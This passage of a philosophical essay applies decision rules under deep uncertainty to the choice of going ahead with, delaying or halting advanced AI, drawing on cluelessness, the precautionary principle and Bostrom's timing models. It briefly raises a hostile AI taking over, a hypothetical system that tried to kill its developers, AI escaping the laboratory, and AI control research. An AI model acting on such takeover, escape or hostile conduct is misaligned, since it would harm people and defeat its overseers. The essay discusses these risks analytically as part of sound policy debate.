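In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility. This rule scores each option by the lowest expected value any member gives it, then picks the option with the highest score. With only the hopeful and worried members, the scores are 20 for going ahead, 64 for waiting and 30 for halting, so the rule favours waiting. If the despairing member joins, going ahead drops to 5 and waiting to 26.5, while halting stays at 30, so the rule favours halting.

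The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility, which allows any option that has the highest expected value for at least one committee member. With only the hopeful and worried members on the committee, the rule allows going ahead and waiting but not halting. Adding the despairing member makes halting permissible too.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that both rules give too much power to extreme members. One despairing person can make maxmin expected utility favour halting, and one hopeful person can make going ahead permissible even if everyone else considers it disastrous. A version of Hurwicz's rule for sets of probabilities combines each option's lowest and highest expected values, but it still gives no weight to anyone in between. Requiring unanimity would not help, because a committee like this one could then not choose anything.

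E-admissibility might appeal to people who want to go ahead, since they would need only one reasonable set of credences on their side. But it still sets a fairly demanding condition. In our table, going ahead has the highest expected value only if

P(A) > 2/3 + 2 × P(B).

So at least one member must be more than two-thirds confident that advanced AI is safe as built. If that member also sees a 5 percent chance that it needs more time, the required confidence rises to 77 percent. Halting is also hard to justify, because it has the highest expected value only for someone who is at least 83 percent sure that AI cannot be made safe in time. These thresholds depend on the invented scores, but anyone can calculate them the same way with their own scores.

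### Doing well enough in most futures

Analysts who advise governments often look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend robust satisficing, which means setting a minimum acceptable outcome and then picking the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

Robust decision making, a method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, puts this idea into practice. Analysts build a computer model, list some policies and test each one in many possible futures. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails, search for further cases that would count against it, and revise the list if they find better policies.

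An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two in 1,611 possible futures. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technology became cheaper at scale or its early users learned something from it. Policymakers could use this result to see what they would have to believe before adding the subsidy. A similar study of advanced AI might show under which assumptions about rivals, safety research and other dangers waiting would fail.

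For our table, the result depends on the standard for "good enough".

| Lowest score that is good enough | Going ahead is good enough in | Waiting | Halting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | A, B, C | A, B, C | Waiting or halting |
| 30 | A | A, B | A, B, C | Halting |
| 50 | A | A, B | none | Waiting |
| 95 | A | none | none | Going ahead |

Under robust satisficing, someone who would be content with mere survival should halt, and someone who would accept only a near-perfect future should go ahead. The rule requires people to state their standard openly, but it doesn't determine what that standard should be.

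Mogensen and Thorstad see two challenges for the method. One is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. To say that an option does well in "most" futures, an analyst needs a way to measure how many futures there are, and counting them has the same weakness as the equal-probabilities rule. This doesn't matter in the table, because of any two options, one does well in every state where the other does. It would matter if waiting were impossible and "good enough" meant a regret of at most 10. Going ahead would then do well in state A, and halting would do well in B and C. Halting would win by two states to one, but dividing A in two would make it a tie.

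Giving equal weight to committee members instead of states may not solve the problem. Averaging the credences of the three members above gives state C a probability of about 42 percent, so a person who treats the weights as probabilities still has a precise credence. Savage made this argument long ago.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that perhaps no member of the committee is correct and the right response to poor evidence is the imprecise credence itself. The weights would then measure how much support an option has, not the probability that a particular member is right. But Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Many advocates of robust decision making describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct set to find. The reply also fails if analysts count states, because exactly one state is true.

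The other challenge is to explain why people should look for an option that is good enough in many futures rather than one that is best in many. In 1966 an analyst called Starr proposed choosing the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of all possible probability assignments. In our table, that option is waiting, which ranks first under about 94 percent of assignments, compared with 4 percent for going ahead and 2 percent for halting. This result is not decisive, because Starr's rule gives every assignment equal weight, which is much like giving every state an equal probability.

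Mogensen and Thorstad find a better answer in the theory of voting. Suppose four members of a ten-person committee prefer going ahead and six prefer waiting. If someone replaces "waiting" with "waiting five years" and "waiting twenty years", and the six split equally between them, going ahead wins with four votes to three for each of the others. Approval voting, in which members vote for every option they consider good enough, would usually prevent this. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, whereas Starr's rule works like an ordinary election. The difference matters for AI because people can divide "waiting" into as many plans as they like.

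This answer works only if the standard for "good enough" stays the same when the list of options changes. Robust decision making usually defines that standard by regret, which depends on the other options, partly because leaders don't want their choices to look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. The end of human life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and so nobody had made a mistake. They also admit that voting methods that need no such standard might be better still.

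In a 2025 article, Thorstad defends a more modest view of robust decision making, as a heuristic that helps institutions choose rather than a theory of which choices are right. His example is London's flood defences, which planners had to design to last until 2100 without reliable local climate forecasts. He considers the method useful because it leads people to look for new options and compare them openly. However, it has no long-run record, because the results of most decisions made with it are still decades away.

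### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties contain a version of the precautionary principle, which says roughly that it is better to be safe than sorry. The versions differ in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 goes further and says that activities should not proceed if people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. If that rule applied to AI, nobody could build advanced AI today.

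Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". Every course creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky courses forbids all of them. For AI, the principle would forbid going ahead, waiting and halting. Maximin has the same problem, because if every course could end in a catastrophe that scores 0, their worst scores are equal and the rule can't choose between them.

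Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, they tend to think nature is kind, and they worry most about dangers that easily come to mind. Someone who worries about rogue AI but takes 170,000 daily deaths for granted may be making these mistakes. This shows that people who want a halt must also count the harm it would do, but it can't show that the fear of AI is exaggerated.

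The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers the objection with a narrower principle, based on conditions that John Rawls suggested for using maximin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner would apply maximin only if:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes
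- all the outcomes under consideration are realistic

That guaranteed minimum must be acceptable. Most of these conditions are plausible for advanced AI, but people will disagree about how much the possible gains matter. Someone who hopes for Bostrom's 1,400-year life cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, and thinks life without advanced AI is reasonably good and secure, may care much less. Gardiner's principle therefore supports halting for people who care little about those gains, and does not apply for others. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that any such principle captures what people mean by caution, and offers a handful of practices from navigation that it says fit people's intuitions better.

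The philosopher Daniel Steel offers another answer. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he builds each version of the precautionary principle from a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same version must not also recommend against it. It must also be efficient, so if the principle consistently recommends two precautions, people should choose the cheaper one.

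For example, suppose a version of the rule forbids any course that leaves at least a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. It would rule out both going ahead and halting, because superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 2 percent from AI and 4 percent from nuclear weapons alone. A version that considers only extinction, with a limit of 0.2 percent, could be consistent. The superforecasters put the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people at 0.38 percent, and the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at less than 0.1 percent, so this version would rule out going ahead but allow halting if the other dangers were also small. Waiting would be the more efficient precaution if it brought the risk from AI below 0.2 percent.

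Steel's consistency requirement answers Sunstein's objection, but in this case we need estimated probabilities to find out which version of the principle is consistent. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) goes further and argues that the principle should not depend on a lack of probabilities. It says a better reason for precaution is that bad outcomes deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. Precaution would then be a matter of degree, as in Buchak's theory, and would no longer forbid a course of action just because its worst outcome is terrible.

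### The case for using probabilities anyway

Bayesians think that a sensible person always needs probabilities, even rough ones. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence about climate change does not determine them, but still advises policymakers to make their best guesses and maximise expected value. Savage and the economist Milton Friedman held that people's choices reveal probabilities anyway. In our table, halting maximises expected value only for someone who is at least 83 percent sure that AI cannot be made safe in time. A Bayesian would ask why someone less sure than that should choose to halt.

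One reply is that acting as if one had a probability doesn't mean one has evidence for it. Sunstein remarks in *‘We simply do not know’* that someone could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, but this doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a more practical worry, which is that a policy that is best according to someone's best guess could be catastrophic according to other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Going ahead beats waiting by 90 to 86 with the hopeful member's credences, but loses by 20 to 64 with the worried member's. It would be odd to risk a loss of 44 for a gain of 4 if nobody can say whose credences are better.

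The Bayesians have a stronger argument, which concerns the list of states. Every rule in this section needs such a list, and someone has to decide what goes on it. If we leave out state C as too far-fetched, waiting scores 90 and 80 while halting scores 30 and 30, so waiting dominates halting. If we leave out state A, going ahead scores 0 in both remaining states and both of the other courses dominate it. Dominitz and Manski warn of mistakes in each direction. A list that is too short makes some options look dominated when they are not, and one that is too long keeps options that people should have discarded. (The further problem of outcomes that nobody has thought of affects every method, including the Bayesian one.)

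Deciding whether a state is credible enough to include means judging how likely it is, so these rules still depend on probability. But they can work with less precise probabilities, since people who could never agree on whether state C has a probability of 5 or 30 percent may still agree that it belongs on the list. The published AI forecasts are good enough for deciding which states to list. They give no one a sound reason to leave out either the state in which AI is safe as built or the one in which it can't be made safe in time.

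Manski thinks that once the list is settled and any dominated options are gone, nobody can show that one of the remaining options is optimal. They can only call their choice "reasonable" by some criterion. He and Dominitz quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting". If they are right, a person who halts because of maximin and a person who waits because of minimax regret disagree without either making a logical mistake.

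Supporters of going ahead can therefore say that it is a reasonable choice if they accept a rule that favours it, but they can't say that unknown odds make it the best one. With the table's scores, they would also need either a strong reason to be optimistic, such as good evidence that AI is safe as built, or a reason to think that waiting is impossible or would achieve much less than its score implies.

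## What if the outcomes that matter most have not been thought of?

All the rules in the last section need a list of ways the world might turn out, and any such list for advanced AI is almost certainly incomplete. Philosophers use the term unawareness for cases where people have not thought of some of the outcomes that matter. This differs from not knowing the probabilities. Ellsberg's players don't know all the probabilities, but they know every colour in the urn, so they can tell that a bet on black or yellow is no worse than a bet on black. Suppose the urn might also contain other colours, with the prizes and fines for those in a sealed envelope. Drawing green might then bring a ruinous fine for a bet on black or yellow but not for a bet on black, so the players could no longer make even that easy comparison.

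People can also be aware of an outcome only as a vague category. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) gives the example of a hostile superintelligence taking over. That category includes a world in which it turns everything within reach into paperclips and a world in which it leaves humans 1 percent of the reachable universe. These outcomes differ so much in value that someone with a firm probability for the category still wouldn't know what value to multiply it by.

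A small gap between two options is easier to overturn than a large one. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that one option leads another by *g* points on the listed outcomes, and that someone reserves a probability *e* for everything not on the list. In the worst case for the leader, the unlisted outcomes give it 0 and its rival 100. The lead then survives only if

(1 − *e*) × *g* > 100 × *e*, or *e* < *g*/(100 + *g*).

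In the last section, the hopeful committee member preferred going ahead to waiting by 4 points and to halting by 60. Unlisted outcomes could reverse the first preference if their probability were above about 4 percent, and the second if it were above 37.5 percent. But nobody knows how much probability to assign to unlisted outcomes, and one of them could be worse than extinction, which would make both limits too high.

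### When unknown effects cancel out

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used a related problem to object to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* explain his argument. Many acts affect, at least indirectly, who will be born, and so have enormous consequences that no one can trace. The consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean". If so, we are clueless, with no idea which of two acts will turn out better overall. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, objects that what matters and whether we can keep track of it are separate questions.

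In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrates the problem with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay is enough to change which child they conceive, so that child's life and all its effects follow from the good deed. These effects grow over the generations, and they will not cancel out in practice. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 8 units away from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000.

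Greaves argues that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The expected value of helping therefore depends only on the effects we can foresee. This argument relies on a limited form of the equal-probabilities rule. Greaves accepts that the unlimited form leads to contradictions, but thinks that rejecting every version would also undermine ordinary medical statistics.

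Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and contrasts them with complex cluelessness, in which:

- we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be much better
- we have other reasons to think the same of the alternative
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other

One of her examples is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The usual estimate of its value counts the deaths of young children it prevents. Saving children also changes population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as exactly balanced. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

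The choice about advanced AI involves both kinds of unknown effect. Halting development and going ahead would each change which children are born, but nobody has any reason to expect the children born under one choice to turn out better than those born under the other. Other effects are harder to set aside. Rival governments might learn to cooperate by enforcing a halt, or the surveillance used to enforce it might outlast its purpose. Both are plausible, and there is no natural common measure for comparing them.

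### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni thinks that this problem affects every choice an impartial person makes, where an impartial person is someone who cares equally about everyone, however far away in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument with three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act fits a good rule of thumb.
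2. If the person's grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect the idealised verdict to favour either act, or to be a tie. They should neither invent a precise number nor force themselves to make a best guess.
3. Our grasp of the consequences of any two acts really is that coarse.

It follows that impartial reasons, on balance, don't favour any act over any other. Mogensen's earlier paper, *Maximal Cluelessness*, found a similar conflict between many of the priorities that people defend on impartial grounds and a plausible rule for deciding under deep uncertainty.

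If DiGiovanni's argument works, it defeats the premise that we can impartially compare going ahead, waiting and halting when their odds are unknown. It also defeats the impartial case for a halt. But DiGiovanni doesn't claim that nothing matters, and people can still act from honesty or compassion.

Bostrom's calculation is less exposed to unforeseen outcomes because it leaves out distant generations. But although its estimate of 40 more years of life without superintelligence comes from death records, its estimate of 1,400 years after a launch is for life in a civilisation that nobody has seen.

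The argument depends heavily on the third premise. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement where they understand how things work and have often succeeded in similar cases. Neither is true of civilisation after superintelligence. People trying to do good on a very large scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a promising project look harmful. The considerations they have found may also be a biased sample, since people tend to notice ideas that interest them or that justify taking action.

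His main example is research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are hostile. He suggests that such work might lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 point, perhaps because it makes companies complacent. He says he made these figures up, and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for a narrower range. He also doubts that we can tell whether humans spreading through space would be better for the universe than a hostile AI doing so, though many people who accept his doubts about control research will reject this one.

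### Why a small benefit does not settle it

Here is an invented example with two ways of filling in the details that we can't see, each as defensible as the other.

| Expected score | Going ahead | Halting |
|---|---|---|
| First way of filling in the details | 70 | 30 |
| Second way | 20 | 50 |
| Range | 20 to 70 | 30 to 50 |

DiGiovanni counts one option as better only if it has the higher expected value on every defensible way of filling in the details. Neither option meets that standard here. Suppose we learn that going ahead would also bring a certain cure for some disease, worth 5 points. Going ahead would then score 75 against 30 on one way of filling in the details and 25 against 50 on the other, so we still couldn't rank the two options. The extra benefit would have to exceed 30 points for going ahead to count as better.

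If the two courses had been equally good, one extra point would have broken the tie. So being unable to rank them is different from finding them equal, and "we have no idea, so we may as well take the cure" is a bad argument on this view.

We can still compare two options when their ranges overlap. If going ahead scored 70 against 50 on the first way and 40 against 30 on the second, the ranges would overlap, but going ahead would be better on both.

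### Acting on a best guess

The most common reply is that people have to choose anyway, so they should choose by their best guess. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason for their choice. People could also decide by flipping a coin, and that wouldn't give them such a reason either.

Gustafsson and others argue that people who refuse to rank their options can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose a government can't rank going ahead and halting, so it halts. Ten years later it has learned nothing and still can't rank them, so it goes ahead. Each choice was permissible, but the government has lost ten years and gained nothing. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people should make each choice without regard to earlier ones, and he finds that assumption less plausible than his own first premise. The government could avoid the loss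 by remembering why it halted and restarting only for a reason.

Others hope that the effects nobody has thought of cancel out in expectation, as in the example of the old lady. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new consideration should change our view of those still undiscovered, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they stayed exactly balanced each time. This is a good objection to exact cancellation, but it doesn't show that the remaining imbalance is large enough to outweigh a big, well-supported difference between two options.

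### Whether vague estimates still help

Gregory Lewis argues that people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions are better than chance, and that similar thinking should produce guesses about large-scale good that are better than nothing. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence but sees no clear way to weigh it against the biases in how people come up with ideas. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill think the ranges are narrower than DiGiovanni supposes, and that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

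In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is only modest evidence for the argument, since its author was one of the judges.

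Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, objects to letting a single extreme estimate block a comparison. Vinding suggests that one option can be better than another to a degree. One of his example measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the table, the midpoints are 45 and 40 and the half-widths are 25 and 10, so going ahead is better to a degree of 5/35, or about 0.14. The cure raises this to 10/35, or about 0.29, so small benefits affect the comparison again.

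Clifton objects that adding the same background events to both options can reverse their ranking on this measure. The ranking also depends heavily on the ends of the ranges, which are the least certain numbers in the table. If the lowest estimate for going ahead were 5 instead of 20, its midpoint would fall to 37.5 and halting would rank higher. Vinding doesn't insist on this measure, but any measure of this kind needs ranges that people have some reason to believe.

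In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts DiGiovanni's framework and argues that it still rules out some options. Suppose a half-hearted policy scores 32 on both ways of filling in the details. Going ahead scores 70 and 20, and halting scores 30 and 50, so neither beats the half-hearted policy on both. But tossing a coin between them does, with expected scores of 50 and 35. This gives an impartial reason to prefer the coin toss to the half-hearted policy, so DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong as it stands. Clifton found the argument neat but doubted its practical force, since an option can be the best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another. The argument also leaves going ahead and halting unranked.

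### Does the argument prove too much?

Every decision has effects that no one has thought of. Greaves notes that choosing a career, having children or giving up caffeine can involve strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people choose without much distress, and she suggests that paralysis over such choices is closer to a pathology than to good reasoning. Richard Ngo argues that if we aren't clueless in ordinary life, it is unclear why we should be clueless about the impartial good. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares DiGiovanni's worry to radical scepticism, whose standard of proof would leave people with almost no beliefs.

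DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and he thinks this happens for the impartial good but not for most everyday aims. This test is reasonable, but people can disagree about how it applies to particular cases. Suppose a company proposed to launch a system that had already tried to kill its developers. Most people would say that an impartial person has reason to prefer stopping the launch. Anyone who agrees must accept that some comparisons between going ahead and halting are possible. The remaining question is how much evidence they require. Present systems provide much less evidence than the system in this example, and much of it is disputed.

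### Counting only the effects one can foresee

Another reply is to ignore the effects about which we are clueless and decide by the rest, a method called bracketing. In the essay that shared second place with Vinding's, someone writing as Impartial Partially defends a version in which we work out which option is better for each person, leave out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and decide based on the people who remain. According to Aldred and Tremlett, DiGiovanni found this version more appealing after reading the essay, but doubted that it would guide action. Giving out bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't tell whether the good outweighs the bad.

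With advanced AI, the result of bracketing depends on which effects count as foreseeable. Deaths from disease during a halt are easy to foresee, because such deaths happen now. If those count and an AI catastrophe is set aside as too speculative, bracketing favours going ahead. It would favour halting if someone instead considered the loss of control over a powerful system foreseeable and a cure for ageing speculative. DiGiovanni objects more generally that the grouping of effects is arbitrary. Bracketing is more useful to someone who can defend a grouping before seeing which course it favours.

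### Does halting leave fewer unknowns?

Some people who favour a halt argue that unawareness affects some of the three courses more than others. They say halting changes the world least, so it should be the easiest course to predict and the least likely to bring unpleasant surprises. They therefore see our ignorance of what will happen mainly as an objection to going ahead.

The argument depends on what we measure change against. Halting AI development would change little compared with today's world, but it would be a large departure from the path AI companies are now on, because governments would have to stop a huge industry everywhere and keep it stopped. The present world is the better starting point for counting unknowns, because we have lived in it and have records of how long people live, how economies grow and how governments behave. A halted world would resemble it for some years,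 whereas a world with superintelligence might stop resembling it almost at once.

That advantage shrinks with time. A list of threats to humanity from 1900 would not have included nuclear weapons, and a world that halted AI for a century would probably invent dangers missing from today's lists. The halt would also be new, since no government has had to enforce a permanent worldwide ban on a technology that runs on ordinary computing equipment. So the claim that halting leaves fewer unknowns is fairly strong for the next decade or two but much weaker for the next few centuries, which matter most on an impersonal view.

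Vinding and DiGiovanni disagree about a similar claim. Vinding favours plans that have few side effects and help people act on considerations they discover later. He thinks that unawareness counts in favour of such plans. DiGiovanni replies that even these plans could have large side effects on which values or systems permanently take hold. He is right that small interventions can have large effects. But the old lady's case shows that large unknown effects don't prevent us from comparing options if nobody has reason to expect those effects to favour one option, so DiGiovanni needs specific reasons to think that modest plans would backfire.

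Fewer unknowns would also narrow the range of outcomes without improving it. In the table, halting ranges from 30 to 50 and going ahead from 20 to 70, and the unknown part of going ahead includes both the highest and lowest scores. A cautious person has a reason to prefer the narrower range, particularly if the worst surprises would be irreversible, but someone who expects a halted world to decline slowly may not. Waiting begins in the relatively familiar world of a halt, but if it ends in a launch, people still face the unknowns of going ahead, except any they discover during the delay.

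## Is waiting for more evidence better than accepting or refusing?

A delay can help in two ways. People may learn something that changes their choice, or they may use the time to make the technology safer. Economists worked out the value of learning in the 1970s while studying decisions about developing wild land.

### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked how the prospect of new information should affect an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their answer with a forest. A government that preserves the forest this year can still turn it into farmland next year, but it can't get the forest back after clearing it. If people may soon learn how valuable the forest is, preserving it has an extra advantage, because the government can then choose again. Economists call this advantage quasi-option value,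 a form of option value.

The same reasoning applies to advanced AI. Suppose launching it now scores 100 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, while never launching it scores 30. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching now has the higher expected score when the chance that the AI is safe is above 30 percent.

Now suppose that ten years of research would reveal for certain whether it is safe. The delay would take 10 points off a successful launch, because some people would die before it. Someone who waits will launch only if the system is safe, and so will score either 90 or 30. If *p* is the chance that it is safe, launching now is better than waiting only if

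100*p* > 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.75.

If waiting could provide an answer, accepting now requires a 75 percent chance of a good outcome, up from 30 percent. The size of this increase depends on how good the information is and how much would be lost by waiting.

| What people learn in ten years | Cost of the delay | Launch now if the chance of safety is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | 30% |
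| The result of a test that catches half of unsafe systems | 10 points | 60% |
| Whether the system is safe | 10 points | 75% |
| Whether the system is safe | 40 points | 43% |

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show in *Quasi-Option Value* that an analyst who ignores information that will arrive later always overstates the value of immediate development. They add that Arrow and Fisher never meant this to rule out irreversible actions. In the example, someone who is 90 percent sure that the system is safe should launch it now. The result is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices and can fail when people choose how much to build.

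Delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during it. The OECD describes a similar conflict over climate change, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, argues that delay often reduces the total benefit and sometimes means losing the chance to act. Waiting for information also gains nothing if no amount of research could resolve our ignorance. Research may be unable to resolve some of the distant effects that make people clueless, but it could probably establish whether a particular AI system obeys its developers.

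### Can people learn without building?

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not development goes ahead. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. They accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest.

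AI safety research involves both kinds of learning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Amodei compares studying them for safety to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls present models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, people who had stopped in 2023 would have learned much less about the danger than people who kept building.

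This supports building systems to study them, but not deploying them everywhere. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the right amount of development depends on how much is needed to get the information, and an oil company doesn't need to develop a whole oilfield to find out whether there is oil. The comparison fails if a system could escape from the laboratory, because building it would then be the irreversible step. Present models may also offer several years' worth of lessons that nobody has had time to learn, in which case a delay now would be worthwhile without any further building.

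### A rule for when to stop waiting

The other benefit of delay is that safety work may reduce the danger. A simple model shows how to weigh this against the deaths that occur in the meantime. Let *P* be the chance that a launch causes a catastrophe, and suppose that safety work makes it fall at a rate *k* a year. Let *m* be the baseline hazard, here the yearly chance of dying before the launch. After *t* years, a person's chance of reaching a good outcome is

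e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*).

The first factor is the chance of living until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor at a rate of *m* and increases the second at a rate of *kP*/(1 − *P*). The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, which gives

*P* = *m*/(*k* + *m*).

If the risk is higher than this, it is better to wait. If it is lower, the delay costs more than it gains.

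Suppose a person's hazard of death is 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to the 40 remaining years in Bostrom's go/no-go test, and the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls at 20 percent a year. Under the rule, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 11 percent, after about 7.5 years. The person's chance of a good outcome is then 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch and 60 percent for a launch after 20 years. If the risk falls at only 2 percent a year, the limit is 56 percent. The starting risk is already below that, so it is best to launch at once.

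The hazard is much lower for humanity as a whole. The superforecasters' estimates imply a risk of about 0.1 percent a year from catastrophes not caused by AI.

| Yearly hazard | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait from 5% risk | From 30% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (a person) | 20% | none | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| 2.5% (a person) | 2% | none | none | none |
| 0.1% (humanity) | 20% | 12 years | 20 years | 23 years |
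| 0.1% (humanity) | 2% | 2 years | 92 years | 118 years |

The hazard of extinction alone is even lower. If it is 0.01 percent a year, and the risk from launching AI starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 20 percent a year, the best wait is about 35 years. The best choice again depends on the unknown odds. For people now alive, an immediate launch is best if the risk is 5 percent, and five years of safety work is best if the risk is 30 percent and the work goes reasonably fast.

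An annual death rate of 2.5 percent overstates deaths during a short delay, so the best waits calculated for existing people are probably too short. At 0.8 percent, roughly the share of the world's population that dies each year, the best wait in the main example is about 13 years instead of 7.5. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, so the best wait is between these two. Bostrom's timing models use the same constant death rate, so the same correction applies to them.

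The rule also gives no value to the years before a launch, so it can never recommend halting. A supporter of a halt should therefore not accept it as a fair comparison of all three options.

### Bostrom's timing models

Bostrom counts the years before a launch. In his simplest timing model, halting is best only if catastrophe is almost certain and safety work achieves nothing. But if people discount future years by 3 percent a year and safety work makes no progress, he finds that halting is already best at a 50 percent risk of catastrophe.

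Otherwise the best delays are mostly a few years or less. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years when safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and 3.9 years when it halves the risk each year. Very slow progress also favours an early launch unless the risk is very high, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The best delays are longest when the risk is high and progress is slow but still reduces the risk enough to justify waiting.

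Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. In one version of the model, the future is discounted, life after a launch is twice as good, and people are somewhat averse to risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and then launch at a risk of 21 percent. Most people who ask for a delay until AI is safe have a much lower risk in mind.

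### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom then divides the delay into two parts, the time until someone could deploy advanced AI and any deliberate pause after that. He expects safety work to be unusually productive at the start of the pause, because researchers could test the real system and use it to help them. Later they would run out of easy problems. In one of his scenarios, the pause goes as follows:

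| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| After that | unlimited | 2% | – |

The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. Bostrom assumed that progress would slow down at exactly these points, so the finding that a short pause is best depends on his schedule. If progress continued at 25 percent a year, the best pause would be longer. His reasons for expecting fast early progress are sensible, but nobody has measured how fast safety work would go at that stage.

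The schedule also explains his advice to move "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the capability is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by only 5 percent a year until then. If the risk were 20 or 50 percent, a planner who could choose when to get the capability and when to launch it would do best to get it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come 3.7 years before the capability would otherwise have arrived.

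But those five years of slower work would also have lowered the risk of extinction. If the risk starts at 50 percent, skipping them means launching at about 26 percent instead of 20. That may be a good trade for people who expect to die soon, but on an impersonal view it is a terrible one, because it saves only five years by adding 6 percentage points to the risk.

The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate while people wait. If medicine had already brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause with a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a low discount rate. If weaker AI systems had doubled the death rate by making the world more dangerous, the best pause with a starting risk of 20 percent would fall from 1.3 years to about 7 months.

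### Letting test results decide

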